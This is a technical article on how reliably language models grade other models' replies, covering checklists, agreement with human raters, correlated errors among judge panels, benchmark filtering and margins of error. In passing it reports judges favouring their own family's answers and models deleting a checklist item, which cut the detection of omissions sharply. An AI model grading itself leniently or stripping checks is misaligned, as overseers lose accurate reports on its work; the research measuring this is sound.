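An ignored remark is also an omission, and judges easily miss omissions unless a checklist item asks about them. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, some reports left out one of the two planted weaknesses. Without a checklist, Sonnet 5.5 passed all of them, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With the person's checklist, Sonnet caught every flaw.

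Asking a model to improve the checklist could bring the problem back. One checklist included an item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. When researchers had models review the checklist, the models deleted that item as "vague", and the share of unforeseen omissions caught using the checklist fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. An evaluator who has a model tidy the insurance rubric should check that the mention item is still there.

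### Judges from late 2026

The newest judges do well on narrow items. *ShellBench* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks and uses GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 90 of its 100 tasks. On 278 verdicts where human annotators reached a consensus, Sol agreed with them 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Tang and colleagues' checker, which uses the same model, reached a slightly lower kappa of 0.70 on empty promises.

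People confirmed 186 of Sol's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. The share of real failures that a judge with this record would miss depends on the balance between passes and fails. Suppose Sol grades 1,000 chat replies on the mention item, passes 900 and fails 100, and people would confirm its verdicts at the same rates. About 55 of the passes and 20 of the fails would be wrong. Sol would be right on more than 92% of the replies but miss 55 of the 135 that ignored the remark, or about 40%.

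Cheaper judges do worse. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three of them on yes/no items, without examples or special tuning. The judges matched the human verdict 76% to 79% of the time on chemistry answers and 70% to 80% of the time on medical chats.

None of these tests covers passing remarks in a chat. The nearest item comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which studies how models set up risk predictions. One of its judge's tasks was to decide whether a model's answer contained a "verbal acknowledgment". The judge agreed with the researchers' own verdicts most of the time, but kappa was low because nearly all the labels were the same. The mention item would have the same problem if almost every reply in the sample passed, so the sample needs enough replies that ignore the remark, even if the evaluator has to look for them.

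### Why a panel of judges doesn't solve it

Using several judges would remove most errors if each judge made different ones. In practice they often make the same ones, and a standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of a panel:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and to a single judge if their errors are identical (ρ = 1).

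In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different prompts didn't eliminate the shared errors.

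A judge with a different design can still make the same mistakes as LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time on the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%.

Reading the judges' reasons may not expose these errors. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (kappa 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five chose a verdict that the human annotator had rejected, usually by preferring one reply where the annotator saw a tie. The researchers then showed people only the reasons judges gave for wrong verdicts. The reasons were coherent enough that readers could identify the judge's verdict 87% of the time, but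 they pointed to the correct verdict only 2% of the time.

One possible cause is that judges reward the same surface features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a polished pitch for a company offering paid tutoring to schoolchildren in China. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. When the researchers made the judges recall relevant facts and write their own rubric before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

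Song and colleagues collected 105,600 evaluations from three judges, covering 32 models and 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.72 on individual pieces of writing. In a follow-up with two of the models, agreement fell further when the judges had to recall facts first. The researchers conclude that much of the original agreement came from formatting, fluency and a confident tone.

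The pitch is a convincing example, but the fall in agreement is weaker evidence. Judges that write their own rubrics will disagree more regardless of their knowledge, and in this experiment just giving them the same rubric headings restored 62% of the agreement. Song and colleagues also didn't compare the new scores with human ones, so the study can't show that the new scores were more accurate.

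If judges do share these habits, a whole panel might pass Reply D's confident promise unless the rubric includes the truthfulness item.

### Clearer wording made judges agree, but not with people

Han and Kim found that rewriting disputed criteria can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. They tested five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Opus, which also acted as editor, split each rubric into smaller criteria and rewrote those the judges had disagreed on most in a trial sample, up to half of the criteria. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way. It had no access to human labels.

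The experiment used 129,770 requests and covered news summaries, medical conversations and short chat replies, all of which people had already rated. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can also handle rating scales and more than two graders. The table shows the change from the original rubric.

| Data | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
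|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat replies | +0.027 | +0.005 |

(The medical row uses a different measure of agreement with people from the other two, so the sizes in that column aren't comparable.)

Only the 0.069 rise in alpha on the summaries, from 0.58 to 0.65, met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance for a real effect. Rewriting the control criteria produced almost none of this gain, so the editor's choice of criteria mattered. But agreement with the experts who had rated the summaries did not detectably change. The 95% interval runs from −0.037 to +0.021, which leaves room for a small effect in either direction.

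On all three kinds of data, the control rubric matched people's judgments slightly better than the rubric with the disputed criteria rewritten, though chance could explain the differences. On the summaries, the share of scores that changed between identical runs fell from 10.2% to 5.1% for Flash-Lite but rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Opus. The medical result is the least informative because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items.

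### Where judges come close to people

Judges do much better when a criterion has an answer they can check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
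| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Checkable task requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two criteria as subjective. On these, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level of agreement among people. On the checkable requirements, it was 88%. The same judges and raters assessed the same answers throughout, so the difference came from the criteria.

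In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, LLM judges also agreed strongly with people on concrete questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues' judges reached 94% on MultiChallenge partly because someone had already done that tracking and reduced each conversation to one question. A judge can check the truthfulness item in the same way if it is given a list of the assistant's tools.

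### Which people to compare with

Testing a grader's accuracy requires human verdicts for comparison, but careful people may disagree about the same reply. For example, if ten people judge whether "Make sure you have travel insurance" passes the mention item, six might say yes and four no.

The usual choice is the majority label, which here would be a pass. This works well when the four dissenters made a careless mistake. But it treats a 6–4 split like a unanimous vote, so a judge that fails the reply counts as completely wrong even though four of the ten people agree with it. This can account for many apparent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had verdicts from several people for 72 of Jev's most confident mistakes, and in 62 of those cases the people disagreed with each other.

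Researchers sometimes remove items on which raters reached no clear majority. ShellBench's accuracy figure leaves out 12 of the 290 verdicts it sampled, and Han and Kim left out medical items on which the physicians tied. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the results, like RubricEval's, do not cover the most doubtful replies.

An expert label makes sense when the expert knows something other people don't. An engineer who knows that the assistant has no scheduler should overrule any number of people who think Reply D's promise sounds fine. Only the Lisbon user would know what they meant by "at some point", so an expert on that is harder to find. A single label also hides how much people disagree. Mikhailov and colleagues had one annotator label each comparison and another person review it, so they can't tell how much of the gap between judges and people comes from individual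 taste.

The third option is to keep the spread of answers, here 60% yes, and compare the judge with individual people. Two people picked at random from the ten would agree only 47% of the time. A judge that passes the reply agrees with 60% of them, so it appears to do better than a person just by siding with the majority.

Averaging human ratings also makes judges look better than they are. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges with the average of all three raters on the checkable requirements, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52, higher than the 0.47 between two human raters. For a fairer comparison, they set one rater aside and compared both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two.

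Close agreement with human ratings can be misleading if the ratings depend on something other than the quality being graded. On one set of answers to Reddit questions, the judges Rao and Callison-Burch tested matched the human ratings 65% to 72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched them 68% of the time.

The three insurance items need reference labels from different sources. Counting sentences gives the label for the proportion item, and someone who knows the assistant's tools should label the truthfulness item. For the mention item, the evaluator should ask several people, use the majority label where most of them agree, and report the judge's results on split replies separately. If the judge passes the general tip and four people out of ten would fail it, that is better evidence that the item is ambiguous than that the judge is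 wrong.

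## Whether scores can be compared between models

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same conversations, each containing a passing remark like the one about insurance, and model X passes the mention item more often than model Y. The evaluator can conclude that X ignores requests less often than Y only if the judge treats both models' replies alike, the choice of conversations doesn't disadvantage either model, and the score measures ignored requests. The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce.

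### One judge for every model

Xu and colleagues had three judges each grade the same set of replies from 14 models. The table shows the task pass rates for six of those models on the part of ComplexIF that uses written rubric items.

| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
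| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of all 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Comparing scores from different judges can therefore reverse a ranking that holds under every judge. All three judges scored Claude Opus 4.6 well above Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet's 74.1% from the most lenient judge is higher than Opus's 73.3% from the strictest.

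The rankings hardly changed as long as one judge scored every model. Any two judges' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97.

The models also need to be run with comparable settings. In the main ComplexIF results, the proprietary models reasoned before answering and most of the open models didn't. On the formatting tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 31.5% with reasoning. Qwen3.5 27B did worse than that without reasoning (22.2%) but better with it (37.6%). Reasoning can also lower a score. On the MultiChallenge leaderboard of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.0% without reasoning and 37.2% at its maximum reasoning setting.

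### How noisy verdicts can give a stable ranking

Judges agree on the ranking even though their kappa on single items is only 0.53 to 0.64. Xu and colleagues suggest that the disagreements average out over thousands of items. If each of a judge's verdicts independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, its number of errors would typically vary by about 22 on ComplexIF's 10,003 items, or 0.2 percentage points. On a 50-item test, it would vary by about 1.5, or 3 points.

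Errors that lean in one direction don't average out, but they can still leave the order intact. The pass rate a judge reports is

observed pass rate = θ × g + (1 − θ) × b

where θ is the share of replies that really pass, g is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and b is the share of bad replies that it wrongly passes. Suppose model X picks up 80% of passing remarks and model Y picks up 76%. The judge passes 98% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. X then scores 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 86.4%, and Y scores 84.1%. The judge shrinks the true gap of 4 points to 2.3, because it multiplies every gap by g − b, but X still comes first.

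The comparison depends on g and b being the same for both models. Suppose Y ends most travel plans with "Make sure you have travel insurance," whether or not the user mentioned it. If this leads the judge to pass 60% of Y's bad replies, Y scores 88.9% and overtakes X. Testing more conversations wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from Y's style and recurs in every batch.

Rankings are also less stable when models' scores are close. The models in ComplexIF ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, averaged over the judges, so most pairs were far enough apart that some noise wouldn't change their order. But two judges disagreed on the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored Sonnet 0.8 points higher than Gemini, while GPT-5.5 scored it 3.6 points lower.

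In the writing tests by Song and colleagues, judges ranked 32 models almost identically, and the models' average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Judges agreed less about individual pieces by the stronger models. The correlation was 0.81 for models without instruction training, 0.76 for reasoning models, and 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score. Some of this drop may occur only because correlations tend to fall when scores are close together. Whatever the cause, agreement on the ranking of all 32 models is little evidence that judges can tell two good models apart.

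MultiChallenge has only one question for each of its 273 conversations, so grading errors are less likely to cancel out. When OpenAI switched the judge from GPT-4o to o3-mini, the scores of its eight models rose by between 5 and 16 points, and two pairs of models swapped order. GPT-4.1 nano went from 5.3 points behind GPT-4o mini to 5.5 points ahead. The other pair, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, ended 0.1 points apart. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o often scored replies wrongly and that o3-mini was more accurate on the samples it inspected, so the ranking from o3-mini is probably better.

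### Judges that favor their own family

A judge model might be lenient toward its own replies or those of related models. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, reported this bias in a test of conversations about images. They avoided it by using only instructions that a program could check.

A judge that gives its own model high marks isn't necessarily biased, since the model may deserve them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at items that a reply failed and calculate

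self-preference ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

The researchers had 12 models judge one another on HealthBench and on IFEval, a set of prompts by Zhou and colleagues whose responses a program can check. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The last column of the table shows how many points a judge added to its own HealthBench score, after adjusting for its overall leniency.

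| Judge | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

(The points also depend on item weights and on good replies that the judge fails, so they needn't follow the ratio.)

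On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 could be anywhere from 0.48 to 2.53. On HealthBench, the verdicts treated as correct came from a majority vote of five LLM judges rather than people, so those figures measure how far a judge departs from other judges.

On coding problems, GPT-5 was far more lenient toward its own code, passing its own failures at 20 times the rate it passed other models' failures. That is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures and so passed at most 5% of other models'.

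Self-preference also varies with the kind of item. On HealthBench, it was comparatively weak for instruction-following items and stronger for items about communication and emergency referrals. It was also stronger for negative items, which describe a fault and deduct points from replies that have it. The mention item is therefore probably among the less affected ones. The truthfulness item, which checks whether a reply makes a promise it can't keep, has the negative form that is more prone to self-preference.

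#### Bias or a hard question

Some apparent self-preference comes from questions that are hard for the judge. If a model gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and it will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). If the judge picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favoring its own answers.

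They reran four earlier studies of judges that compare pairs of answers. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked the substitutes more often than its own wrong answers. But on general chat prompts, Gemma 2 9B still picked its own inferior answers 22.9 points more often than the substitutes.

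Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares the judge's own failures with other models' failures, which may be easier to spot. To check this, they split the coding results into four groups by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain most of the coding result. They didn't report the same check for IFEval, where the evidence for bias was already weak.

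#### What reduces it

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8%, so the judges seem to favor the kind of answer they would write themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces a judge's preference for its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges favored their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. Pombal and colleagues found no such improvement on IFEval. In their test, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

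Two of Xu and colleagues' judges were also among the models tested. Xu and colleagues checked whether one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, favored itself. It scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but it also scored two unrelated weak models 3.0 and 3.9 points higher, so they found no clear sign of favoritism.

Xu and colleagues' published scores allow the same check for Claude Opus 4.6. It scored itself 8.3 points higher than the other two judges did, and it scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.0 points higher. Those are its two largest differences, and the average for the 11 models from other companies was 4.8 points. This could be self-preference, but Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the rubric items, and related models may interpret them as intended. Only human verdicts could separate the two explanations. Averaging the three judges' scores, as the main results do, cuts the effect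 of any one judge's favoritism to a third.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has been MultiChallenge's only judge since February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro led the March results by 2.3 points. A slight bias toward Gemini models would be enough to explain that lead. There is no direct evidence of such a bias, and grading with narrow written questions leaves less room for it than grading out of ten would. Having another company's model judge the same replies would help settle the question.

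### Conversations chosen because some models failed

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of six models had failed, which puts those six at a disadvantage even against models that are no better.

Suppose all six models would pass 60% of the candidate conversations, and that they fail independently of one another. A conversation survives the filter if at least three of them fail, which happens 45.6% of the time. For a conversation that model A passes to survive, at least three of the other five must fail it, which happens 31.7% of the time. A's score on the surviving conversations is therefore

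0.60 × 0.317 / 0.456 = 42%

A seventh model exactly as good as A but not used in the selection still scores 60%. Real models tend to fail the same hard conversations, so the true disadvantage is smaller than 18 points. It would disappear only if all models failed exactly the same conversations.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the six models, scored 12.9% with GPT-4o as the judge. OpenAI later reported 27.8% for the November version, using MultiChallenge's default judge, which was also GPT-4o. The newer version may be better, but the filter would also produce a rise like this if the two versions were equally good.

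Sirdeshmukh and colleagues acknowledge the bias against the six but argue that comparisons between later models from those companies and existing open models are still fair. That is true only if the later models don't share their predecessors' weaknesses, and a successor trained on similar data may well share some.

Keeping only the tasks that one model can solve can also raise that model's score relative to others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ComplexIF tasks that use rubric items, and Xu and colleagues kept only those it could solve, including some that other models couldn't. Opus then scored highest on those tasks, 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody has measured how much of that lead comes from this filtering.

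A developer could easily repeat the MultiChallenge problem by searching its own chat logs for conversations like the Lisbon one in which its assistant gave a reply like Reply A. Any competitor would look better on that set. It's fairer to choose the conversations before seeing any model's replies, or to take equal numbers of failures from each model being compared.

### Item rates and task rates

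Item and task pass rates can put the same models in a different order. These are the averages over the three ComplexIF judges.

| Model | Items met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.9% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.3% | 70.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second when scored by items and fifth when scored by tasks. Two models can miss the same number of items and get different task scores, depending on how the misses are spread across conversations. For example, a model that misses ten items fails ten tasks if each miss is in a different conversation, but two tasks if five misses are in one conversation and five in another.

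The task pass rate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of the items that a reply meets, and each mistake is independent, the chance that a perfect reply fails its task rises with the number of items.

| Items in the task | Chance that a perfect reply fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 − 0.97⁷ = 19% |
| 20 | 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46% |

ComplexIF tasks have 6.8 items on average, so a perfect model would score about 81% with this judge. If the judge's mistakes cluster in certain replies, fewer tasks would fail. Either way, task pass rates from benchmarks with short and long rubrics aren't comparable, even with the same judge.

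Neither total shows which model ignores fewer requests, because a model could ignore more of them and still get a higher total from the other items. The evaluator has to report the mention item separately, as a share of the conversations that contain such a request.

### Whether the gap is larger than chance

A different set of conversations would have given slightly different scores. For a pass rate p measured on n conversations, the usual 95% margin is

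margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 65% on 273 conversations has a margin of error of 5.7 points. The original MultiChallenge score was a plain average of the four category scores, so a conversation in the smallest category counted almost three times as much as one in the largest. If the leaderboard still averages scores this way, the margin is about 6.1 points.

In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel listed Gemini 3 Pro at 65.67%, GPT-5.1 at 63.41% and GPT-5 at 63.19%. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.1 by about six conversations, and GPT-5.1 led GPT-5 by less than one. With margins of error of about 6 points, these scores don't show which of the three is best.

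Since all three models answered the same conversations, a paired comparison is more precise. It counts only the conversations that one model passed and the other failed. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had different results on 55 of the 273 conversations. For a clear lead, one model would have to pass about 35 of those and the other 20, but a gap of six conversations means a split of roughly 30 to 25. At that rate of disagreement, a benchmark would need about 1,500 conversations for the margin of error to shrink to the same percentage as the gap.

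The leaderboard reports much smaller margins of 2.20, 2.11 and 1.63 points for these three models. The margin for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is 0.38 points, about the value of one conversation. Margins this small can't account for the choice of conversations, so they probably show how much a score varies when the same 273 conversations are run again. They are useful for predicting the result of a rerun, but a claim about how models treat users in general needs the wider margin. The top three models' ranges overlap even with the leaderboard's margins.

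A test of passing remarks is likely to be smaller. With 50 conversations and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points. Twenty variants of the Lisbon conversation add less information than 20 unrelated conversations, because a model that misses one variant will probably miss others. The same caution applies to ComplexIF, whose 1,471 rubric tasks come from 517 seed prompts.

### What a comparable report should state

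The current leaderboard lists a MultiChallenge score of 39.4% for GPT-4.1, in addition to the two scores OpenAI published. Readers can't use any of these scores without knowing how the evaluator produced it. A report on a test of passing remarks could include these details.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge and version | GPT-6.1 Sol for every model, one item per call |
| Rubric version | Version 2, with all earlier replies scored again |
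| Models' settings | Reasoning on, and empty replies count as failures |
| Choice of conversations | 400, chosen before any model replied |
| Repeats | Three replies per conversation, each judged once |
| Margin | 4 points, allowing for the choice of conversations |
| Human check | 100 replies from each model, with the judge's error rates for each |

The human check lets the evaluator correct the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a sample that both people and the judge have labeled, and how to include the uncertainty of that sample in the margin. Solving the earlier formula for the true pass rate gives

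θ = (observed pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Model Y scored 88.9% because the judge passed 60% of its bad replies. With Y's own error rates, the formula gives (0.889 − 0.60) / (0.98 − 0.60), or 76%, which is correct. With the rates measured on X's replies, it gives 84%, which still wrongly puts Y ahead of X, at 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to use the same error rates for different models without a reason. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

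The weak point is that the sample would contain few failures. A random 100 replies from Y would include only about 24 that ignored the remark, so the estimate that the judge passes 60% of them would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Halving that margin would take nearly 400 labeled replies from Y. That is almost as many replies as there are conversations in the test, so the evaluator could use the human grades instead of the judge's.
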